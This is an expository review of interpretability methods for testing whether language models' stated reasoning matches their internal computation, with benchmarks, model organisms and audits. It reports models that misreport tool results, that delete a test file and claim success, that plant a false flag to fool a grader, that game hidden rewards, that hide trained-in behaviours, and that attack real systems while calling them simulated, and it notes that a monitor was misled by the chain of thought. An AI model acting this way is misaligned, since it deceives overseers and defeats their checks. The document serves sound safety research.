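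The method tests whether a stated step is correct, not whether it faithfully reports how the model reached its result. Ideally, it would flag "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" whether the model had copied the total or added badly. It would also pass a correct sum that the model had copied from the prompt. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues don't claim that the method tests faithfulness. They present it as a scientific instrument and consider it too computationally demanding for everyday checking.

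### Measuring the distance between text and computation

Shen and colleagues designed CIE-Scorer to test faithfulness directly. To save computation, they trace only a few tokens in each sentence of a chain of thought. They choose tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed it. A small network turns the attribution graph for each sentence into a vector. They then build two larger graphs in which each node is a sentence. The internal graph represents each sentence by this vector, while the external graph uses the model's average activation over the sentence's words. Both graphs link each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors.

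The score is the cost of matching one graph to the other:

distance = min over π of Σ [α (A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α) ‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] π(i,k) π(j,l)

X contains the sentence vectors, and A contains the strengths of the links between sentences. The matching π pairs sentences i and j in one graph with k and l in the other, and α sets the weight of the links relative to the sentences. Training makes the distance small for chains of thought that people labelled faithful and large for those they labelled unfaithful.

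The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning, using FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought with such labels. They also adapted Circuit-based Reasoning Verification to the same task. The table shows how often each method agreed with the labels.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Circuit-based Reasoning Verification | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | Ran out of memory | 52.9% |
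| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology | 78.0% | Ran out of memory | 70.2% |

CIE-Scorer roughly halved peak memory use compared with the older method and cut the number of tokens traced by 62% to 69%. Where both methods could run, it took 68% less time on the misconception questions and 47% less on algebra. The whole experiment fitted on one 80-gigabyte chip. The savings in memory and time are real, but the model is small, and on algebra CIE-Scorer was only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a language model that only reads the text. Detectors also transferred poorly between algebra and other subjects.

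The distance could help an expert decide what kind of problem to look for. The mismatch was mostly in the sentences themselves when annotators judged that a chain of thought justified an answer the model had already chosen. It was mostly in the links when they judged that the steps didn't really connect to the question or the answer.

These percentages depend on labels that annotators assigned from observable signs, such as steps that don't support the conclusion, without any record of what caused the model's answer. A detector that matched every label could still miss a well-argued chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used, which is the case an expert comparator most needs to catch. The method also builds its external graph from the model's activations, so it compares two internal descriptions and doesn't test what the sentences claim. In the triangle case, a large distance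 would be a reason to examine the last step more closely, but the expert would still have to patch the planted total to find out whether it produced the 32.

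## Investigating a suspected mismatch from start to finish

An expert who suspects that a model's stated reason is false has to decide which tests to run first and what to do when they disagree. Interpretability researchers don't seem to have an agreed standard for this. The following order draws on published investigations, mostly by Anthropic:

1. State the claim to test and at least one rival explanation.
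2. Write down what each explanation predicts, and fix the text positions, layers and scoring rules.
3. Read the model's internals at those positions.
4. Check the reading with a second method that tends to fail in different ways.
5. Intervene on the suspected cause.
6. Run controls, such as random interventions and comparable harmless text.
7. Report the results, including the tests that failed.

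Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a similar workflow, in which natural language autoencoders supply hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods test them. But even for the first reading, decoding every position in a transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, so the expert has to choose positions. Anyone who chooses them after seeing some results can easily find what they expected. Published accounts rarely mention predictions recorded in advance. The work on unspoken test awareness comes closest, because the researchers clearly expected each manipulation to move their measure in a particular direction.

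### The tool that returned 492

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found in automated tests that the model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model gave 491 as the tool's result and didn't mention the conflict. Its instructions said that the user couldn't see tool outputs, but also told it to report results accurately.

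The transcript alone proves that the model's report was false, so the open question is why the model wrote it. An expert could have set out three explanations and their predictions beforehand:

| Explanation | Inside the model before it writes 491 | If the problem is too hard to solve without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| It reused an answer it had already worked out | 491 is present before the tool runs, and the reply draws on it | It reports the tool's number |
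| It noticed the error and silently corrected it | 491 is present, along with signs that 492 is wrong | It reports the tool's number |
| It planned to mislead the user | Signs of deception appear before the answer | It may still misreport the number |

The first reading pointed towards the third explanation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 system card reports that features related to bugs and deception were active, which led the researchers to ask whether the model intended to deceive. They then computed an attribution graph for the answer and found two competing paths. One ran from the tool's output through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, stronger path ran from a feature for numbers ending in 91 that became active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool.

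Descriptions decoded from the activations supported the same account, suggesting that the model had worked out 491 in advance and then attended back to that result. They mentioned deception only at the reported answer, not at the tokens leading up to it. On the token after 491, one description was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

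The investigators concluded that the model had reused its own answer and only then represented internally that its report was misleading. Reusing the answer explained the 491 without requiring a motive, and the signs of deception appeared too late to have caused it. This conclusion is reasonable, but the timing argument depends on the tools having found no earlier plan, and they could have missed one in another layer or form. The evidence is also weaker against silent correction than against planned deception, because the tool's 492 did reach the computation that produced the answer.

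Neither published account describes an intervention on the model. The obvious one, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature, would not have distinguished the three explanations, because it should make 491 less likely under all of them. Even a model that planned to lie about the tool would still need the number. Suppressing any deception-related activity before the answer would be a better test. The model's report should become more accurate if it had planned to mislead, and nothing should change if it had reused its answer.

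The absence of a plan doesn't make the report honest. According to the investigators, the model internally represented its answer as misleading after writing it, but didn't correct it.

### When a suspicious reason holds up

Timing also mattered in a case where the check supported the stated reason. A user asked Opus 4.6 to help disguise test prompts so that the model being tested could not recognise them. Opus 4.6 refused and wrote that helping would undermine safety evaluations. This reason made little sense, since the user was trying to improve the evaluations, and Anthropic's researchers wondered whether it was a cover story.

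They found features for harmful and deceptive requests already active while the model was reading the prompt. Where the model gave its reason, they found no further features for concealment or false excuses. The model had apparently misjudged the request and then accurately reported its judgment. Without comparing the two positions, an investigator might have taken the deception features as evidence that the model was lying, when they more likely described its view of the user's request.

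### A second method with different weaknesses

Two tools that read the same activations can make the same mistake, so the best confirmation comes from evidence that doesn't rely on reading those activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Decoded activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

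This led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This was evidence independent of the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions of activations can include false details. An outside expert would need access to the training data to make the same check.

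When the second method doesn't confirm the first, the report should include both results. Anthropic gives an example in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. References to a grader appeared in the decoded activations at about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", but the model never wrote about grading.

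A sparse autoencoder had a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the decoded text because it mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but the mentions all came from one tool applied to overlapping context, and the prompt included a statement that most of the reward came from making the tests pass. The evidence for awareness of breaking a rule is stronger because it comes from two methods rather than one.

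### Editing a decoded belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene in a simpler case. They gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. This comparison alone shows that the formula changed the answer. The text decoded from the model's activations suggests how the formula may have done so, since it describes the model as knowing that even numbers earned a reward and weighing both kinds of answer.

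To test this, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at the last character of the formula. They averaged the resulting change over five descriptions and added it to the model's activations at that position, as in the earlier experiment that turned a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when the researchers added a random vector. It always answered with a number, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the model.

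This result is more convincing than the rhyme result. The edited text in the rhyme experiment contained the word the researchers hoped to produce, so the edit might just have promoted that word. This time, they changed only whether even numbers earned a reward or a penalty, and the model's choice of number changed accordingly. The decoded text also described the model as suspecting an alignment test, but the edit provides no evidence that it did.

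The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. An outside expert who tried to repeat the experiment there might wrongly conclude that the original finding was false. The report therefore needs to record the sampling settings as well as the prompt and the model version.

Interventions can also have the opposite of the intended effect, so an expert should try both amplifying and suppressing a feature, at several strengths. In another Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made it stop, often with an explicit refusal. Suppressing the same feature also made it search less, because it went back to ordinary ways of doing the task. Someone who tried only one direction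 would have misunderstood the feature's role.

### A flag that denied the macro

During training, an early version of Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, Python or scripts. It used a macro anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. Its written output didn't explain why.

The decoded activations on that variable's tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". Those on other tokens included speculation about what a grader would check. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was reasoning about how to fool a grader without writing it down.

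The transcript alone shows that the flag was false and had no function in the script. The internal evidence concerns only the flag's purpose, and it is suggestive at best. Someone who saw the variable in a script full of macros would probably guess that it was meant to fool a checker, and the language model that writes the descriptions could have made the same guess. Anthropic states that it did not test whether the model's awareness of a grader affected the output. A researcher could edit the decoded text to say that nobody will check the script, as in the odd-number case, and see whether the model still adds the flag. A random edit of the same size would be the control.

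### What internal evidence added to incident reports

In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* applied similar methods to four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The prompts described hacking exercises without internet access, but the environments were misconfigured and the internet was reachable. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

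In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. In the first check, which did not require interpretability, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output on its own and judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

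The researchers then re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, signs of a real network raised how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% of runs to 88%. Its behaviour hardly changed, and it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. This is strong evidence that its stated belief was not the main reason for its actions. The belief did have some effect, since an explicit line saying that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route every time.

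Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, gave a reason that was mistaken but did affect its actions. It had attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and when asked, it usually said it was authorised to do so. In repeated runs, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

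The internal evidence was weaker. The researchers looked for it in three places:

| Internal sign | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Words of doubt, such as "perhaps", when Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Decoded text indicating a real environment when Mythos 5 called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
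| Decoded text describing rationalisation in an internal research model's answers | 10 of 210 answers | None found in answers where it chose to stop |

The first result came from a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The difference from the matched text is only 3.4 percentage points. The second result is harder to interpret because there is no comparison rate and the word "real" can be ambiguous. One description mentioned that "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which might only mean that the page worked.

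The third comes from answers in which the research model said it would not attack real targets but then carried on with its task. The control is sensible but may be too small. The model said it would not proceed in 225 answers, and it stopped in 15 of them. If those 15 were the comparison group, and rationalisation were equally common in them, the chance of finding none would be (200 ÷ 210)¹⁵ ≈ 48%.

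A similar search of Mythos 5's answers found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430. Anthropic points out that these may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise that text. Anthropic considers the internal results inconclusive by themselves and "weakly suggestive" that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That verdict seems right, and the experiments with altered evidence would support nearly the same conclusion without the internal results.

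The incident also shows why investigators should assess a model's actions before reading the reasons it gives. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of the text but not of the activations. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. In a separate incident, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That incident has already been reviewed twice, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and in an independent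 report from the institute, both published in October.

### Writing the report

Anthropic summarises the September findings in a table that rates each model's behaviour from red to green. The colours show how worrying a finding is, but only the wording, such as "weakly suggests", shows how strong the evidence is. An expert comparator should report the two separately, because readers could otherwise mistake a worrying but poorly supported finding for an established fact. Readers also need to know which tests were not run.

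For the tool that returned 492, a short report based on the two published accounts could look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. |
| Observed | The tool returned 492. An attribution graph traced the 491 mainly to a feature active before the tool call. Decoded text mentioned deception at the reported answer but not before it. |
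| Inferred | The model reused an answer it had computed while reading the problem, then registered that its report was misleading. Two methods support this, but both depend on reading the same network. |
| Not examined | Whether suppressing deception-related activity before the answer changes the report. Whether the model also misreports results it can't compute itself. Whether other misreported tool results have the same cause. |
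| Verdict | The report to the user was false. The evidence favours a reused answer over a plan to deceive, but no intervention has tested this. |

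## How often the checks are right when the truth is known

Anthropic's investigators concluded that the model in the 492 case had reused its own answer, but nobody can confirm that they were right. To measure how often a method is right, researchers need cases where they already know the truth. They can create such cases by running a model many times with and without a hint, or by setting tasks where the output reveals the steps that produced it. They can also train a flaw into a model and check which methods find it. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology.

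### Flaws that are easy to find

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar built a model organism that closely resembles the case an expert comparator would face. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to take answers from hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning. The trained model never mentioned the hints in its chain of thought, but it answered 98% of questions correctly with them and 38% without, so the hints account for its correct answers on about 60 of every 100 questions.

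They then used transcoders made for the original model to look for traces of this training. Training had presumably added computation where the transcoders failed to reproduce the new model's activations. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that were never active in the original model were active in the new model on every prompt tested. These features would help a comparator only if they stayed inactive on prompts without hints.

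The part of the change specific to hints was about a tenth of the total, and the transcoders could not distinguish it from harmless changes in format. The failures followed nearly the same pattern for correct and wrong hints (r = 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content, but a change in format could produce the same correlation. Their experiment located where training had altered the model but did not produce a detector with a known error rate.

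The way researchers train a flaw into a model also affects how easy the flaw is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

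An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, and it didn't use the tested model's internals. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, the success rate with this tool was 86.6%.

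Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. A researcher who tested only the first group would have concluded that internal access helps. Training on documents may leave an explicit description of the behaviour in the weights that a tool can find, while a flaw that arises by accident might not leave one. The results also depend on the investigator, which sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence a tool had provided.

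### A plain reader and a word count

Anyone with the full chain of thought can ask a language model to read it and judge whether a hint influenced the answer. This takes little compute and no access to the network's internals, so a method that needs that access is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate.

A word-count classifier is an even simpler baseline. It counts how often each word appears in a chain of thought, gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and learns which words go with which label. It can't follow an argument, so a probe that does no better may have learned only that influenced answers contain more hesitant wording.

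Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes, word counts and GPT-5.2 as a reader on nine tasks. In one task, Qwen3-32B answers a question after the prompt mentions a Stanford professor's answer, and each method must tell whether the model deferred to the professor or reached the answer on its own. This hint is always correct. In an earlier version, hints could be wrong, and readers scored above 0.96 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, largely because they could check whether the answer was right.

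For the final version, the researchers scored each method by multiplying the share of influenced answers it caught by the share of independent answers it cleared. Guessing would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Method | Questions like those used for training or tuning | Questions about everyday physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, given no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

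The reader was most accurate on familiar questions, and the attention probe was most accurate on unfamiliar ones. The second result is more relevant to an expert, who will rarely have training examples that match the disputed answer. But it comes from only 20 questions, so a few unusual ones could have produced the probe's lead.

In a similar task, the user gave an opinion on a moral dilemma. GPT-5.2, given a few examples, scored 0.825, and a linear probe scored 0.809. Both fell to about chance when the question was instead whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. On that question, a simple measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning ranked an influenced answer above an uninfluenced one 83% of the time. A method could therefore do well on the sarcasm task by detecting uncertainty rather than the user's influence.

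The labels are also less certain for a single answer than for a whole question. Suppose a model chooses B in 30% of runs without the hint and 60% with it. About half of the hinted runs that end in B would probably have ended in B without the hint, but all of them get the label "hint-following". Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scores for this, though no adjustment can identify which answers the hint changed.

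Language-model readers lost to another method on six of the nine tasks. The largest gap was in predicting whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Every probe ranked a stopping case above a continuing one more than 90% of the time, even on kinds of question it wasn't trained on, while GPT-5.2 nearly always predicted a stop. The count of six overstates the advantage of probes, because the researchers favoured tasks where readers do badly. The trained methods also had many labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most. A newer reader might also do better, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts very differently in Redwood's hint tests.

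The Jacobian lens has had a similar test, but the only account is a forum comment under Neel Nanda's review, so it deserves less weight than a full paper. The commenter used the lens on a model organism that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 on new cases, against 0.690 for word counts, but this lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance for a win. On control prompts without hints, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter calls this chance, but the reported uncertainty range, 0.532 to 0.659, is entirely above 0.5. The comment reasonably concludes only that the lens has not yet been shown to work better than word counts.

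### Where the labels come from

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using tasks where the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken. The triangle case is roughly similar, since an answer of 32 suggests that the model used the planted total. The paper's benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. Most existing measures of faithfulness performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best measure ranked an unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a faithful one 70% of the time, and the best figure for single steps was 59%.

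Methods that read activations have since done better on this benchmark. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* presents VERITAS, which compares faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same question and uses the Jacobian lens to find words associated with the difference. A classifier then tracks those words through the layers and the text. The table gives results for Qwen3 as balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unfaithful and faithful chains classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

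| Method | BonaFide | Algebra | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.719 |
| Probe on the last token of the chain | 0.819 | 0.730 | 0.561 |
| Answer tracing, which uses output probabilities | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Language model reading the text | 0.581 | 0.673 | 0.606 |

On BonaFide, activations clearly contain information the reader missed. An ordinary probe captured most of it, so the lens added little there. On logic, VERITAS beat a method that needs only output probabilities by just one percentage point.

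The algebra and logic labels are human judgments from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which CIE-Scorer's developers also used. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found that these labels are closely tied to whether the answer is correct. Of the chains that annotators called unfaithful, 69% had wrong answers. Marking every wrong answer as unfaithful gave a ranking score of 0.696, where guessing scores 0.5. None of the purpose-built measures they tested beat that, and the only method that did was GPT-4o-mini reading the text, which scored 0.782 on the full set. A detector can therefore score well on this benchmark by spotting mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.830 at separating faithful reasoning from after-the-fact justification when the answer was correct, but its score fell to 0.679 when the answer was wrong.

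A common test removes steps from the chain of thought and treats a change in the answer as a sign of faithfulness. It scored 0.349, well below chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, while a justification built around one answer no longer supports it once a step is removed. If they are right, an expert who relies on this test would tend to trust the wrong chains of thought.

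Researchers have also tested whether artificial examples make good training data for probes. They told models to pick an answer first and then justify it, and trained probes to recognise the resulting reasoning. These probes did not work on chains of thought that people had labelled unfaithful, but probes trained on answers that models had changed because of an unmentioned hint worked on some of them. A model that rationalises on instruction apparently represents the task differently from one that does so unprompted, so a detector's accuracy on instructed examples may be a poor guide to its accuracy on real ones.

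Even labels based on hints can be disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* would count some of these chains of thought as incomplete rather than unfaithful, and a detector's measured accuracy depends on which label is used.

### Models trained to explain themselves falsely

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, controlled the explanations as well as the hidden behaviour. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts, using hidden rules that each depended on one to four of the facts. One rule flagged a policy violation when oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and another third to cite unrelated facts, such as whether the user was authorised. The rest had no training in explanation.

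GPT-5.1 proposed a rule to explain a model's decisions, using ten examples of them and the output of one tool. GPT-4.1 then applied the proposed rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
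| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when the explanations were true. When they were false, only gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, reliably improved the predictions. The other internal tools gave about the same results as using no tool.

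Zhong and colleagues explain the difference by examining how each method scored the facts. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores under relevance patching, but about 2% under the logit lens. Under the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact it was. The lens mostly picked up what the prompt was about, while gradients picked up what affected the decision. A comparator needs information about what affected the decision to test a stated reason.

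Predicting new decisions is harder than checking an explanation, because it also requires exact thresholds such as the 70. Naming the right facts would be enough to expose a false explanation. For the models with false explanations, relevance patching scored 75.6% at naming the facts, compared with 64.2% for the examples alone. This score penalises both missing facts and wrongly named ones.

A program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples predicted 78.5% of the decisions of models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. This weakens the case for internal access even here, although the program started with the form of the rule, which an expert would not know. The sparse autoencoders and transcoders were at a disadvantage because they came from a public collection made for Gemma before this training. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent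 spend about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the best method. This improved accuracy by one or two percentage points, mostly within the margin of error.

### An audit using decoded activations

Natural language autoencoders did better in a test of whether an AI agent could discover a hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal why.

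Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could discover that a model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when it could read decoded activations but not the training data. Without the decoded activations, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found decoded text that described this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes but not for the model's motive for adding it.

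The improvement is at least fourfold, but the agent still failed in 85% or more of its attempts. The result also depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network included references to individual preferences but not to reward models. In another condition, where the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the decoded activations did not help.

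The autoencoder began as a copy of the flawed model, so it had some knowledge of the fake study before it read any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret their result as drawing out that latent knowledge. This is acceptable in an audit, which aims to discover what a model has learned. But the decoded text could mislead an expert comparing reasons for one answer, because it could describe knowledge in the weights that played no part in that answer.

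Tests with hidden words show more clearly how often readings are false. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It reports results at positions where the prompt was identical for every model, so the decoder can't have taken the word from the prompt. The decoded text at those positions named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time.

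*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test in which false mentions were rare except for generic words. With one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the readings for models hiding a different word. Counting only correct mentions would therefore have made the method look unusually good at detecting "book".

### What one alarm is worth

How likely a flag is to be right depends on how common mismatches are, as well as on the check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers have stated reasons that don't match the internal reasoning, and a check catches 80% of these mismatches but wrongly flags 10% of the other answers.

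| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No mismatch | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. Among the 865 answers that pass, 10 still have a mismatch, which is 1.2% compared with 5% before the check. In general,

share of alarms that are right = cm ÷ (cm + f(1 − m))

where c is the share of mismatches caught, f is the share of other answers wrongly flagged, and m is the share of all answers with a mismatch.

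Many benchmarks contain similar numbers of faithful and unfaithful cases, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose a check flags 80% of answers that have a mismatch and 10% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 answers had a mismatch, the check would raise 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right. If only five had a mismatch, about 4% of its alarms would be right.

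If the attention probe were equally accurate on influenced answers and on the others, its score of 0.67 on unfamiliar questions would mean it classified about 82% of each group correctly. If 50 of 1,000 answers were mismatches, it would flag 41 of them correctly and about 172 other answers wrongly, so roughly one flag in five would be right.

A second check can make the alarms much more reliable. If an expert retests the 135 flagged answers with another method that has the same error rates, 32 true alarms and about 10 false ones remain, so 77% of the remaining alarms are right. However, 18 of the 50 mismatches now go undetected. The calculation assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods use the same activations, the second check would probably remove far fewer of the false alarms.

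## Whether interpretability findings can certify faithfulness

Even if an expert's check sometimes fails, the expert can still sign a useful statement about a model's reasoning, as long as the statement claims no more than the evidence supports. An expert comparing the model's stated and internal reasoning might sign any of four statements, which need very different amounts of evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it requires |
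|---|---|
| The stated reason for this answer is false, or it omits a cause that mattered | A controlled test on this run in which an unstated cause changes the answer, or the stated cause does not |
| We found no mismatch in this answer | A list of the rival explanations tested, and how often each test catches a real mismatch |
| Mismatches are rare on this kind of task | A random sample of answers from that task, and a check with known error rates |
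| This model's stated reasoning is faithful | Evidence that covers every kind of use, including inputs nobody has tried |

One good demonstration is enough to report a mismatch. Suppose the planted total in the triangle case is changed to 34, and the model writes 34 but otherwise writes the same steps. The expert can then report that the stated addition did not produce the answer, however much of the network remains unexplained. Some mismatches can be detected without internal access. Barez and colleagues consider such access essential only for shortcuts hidden behind coherent text, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup table for addition.

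A result of "no mismatch found" depends on which explanations the expert tested as well as on the model. An expert who has ruled out copying from the prompt may not have considered that the model memorised the answer during training. Readers will tend to take the result to mean that the stated reasoning is faithful, so the report should name the explanations that the expert tested.

### The argument for a general certificate

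The case for certifying that a model's stated reasoning is faithful in general rests on five premises:

1. The tools capture every cause that matters to the answers.
2. What the tools report about those causes is true.
3. Only one explanation fits the evidence.
4. The answers tested represent the ones people will rely on.
5. The model hasn't changed since the tests, and nobody has trained it against them.

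A model that passed under these five conditions could justifiably be certified as faithful. It is doubtful that current methods meet any of the five, but some of the shortcomings are much easier to fix than others.

### Causes that the tools miss

Every tool described so far leaves something out. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering of a model still felt "far out of reach".

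The best reply is that an expert doesn't need to find every cause, because interventions can put an upper bound on how much the missing ones matter. Suppose the expert swaps the internal value of the hypotenuse in 200 runs, and the perimeter changes as the stated equation predicts in 198 of them. Any causes the tools missed made the prediction fail in only two runs.

This works only for causes that varied during the test. If none of the 200 prompts contained a planted total, we can't infer from the result what the model does when it finds one. The expert can add prompts with planted totals, then prompts with a user's opinion, and so on, but has to think of each influence first. The expert can therefore establish completeness only for a list of named influences.

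### Readings that pass the usual checks

An interpretability tool can find a real cause of a model's behavior and still give an incorrect description of it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides an example from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons (single numbers inside the feed-forward layers) to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on reworded questions and on ten new ones.

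When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals, the lead barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, typically within 0.12 of their average, when a typical value was about 2.5. The model seems to need this constant signal to answer at all, but Yavuz found no sign that the signal carried information about any particular city. Without this test, an investigator might well have reported that the neurons held the model's knowledge of the capital.

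The random-neuron control that many studies use would not have caught this mistake. Swapping in values from a similar question caught it, so experts can at least test the premise that readings are true, and they can keep adding better controls.

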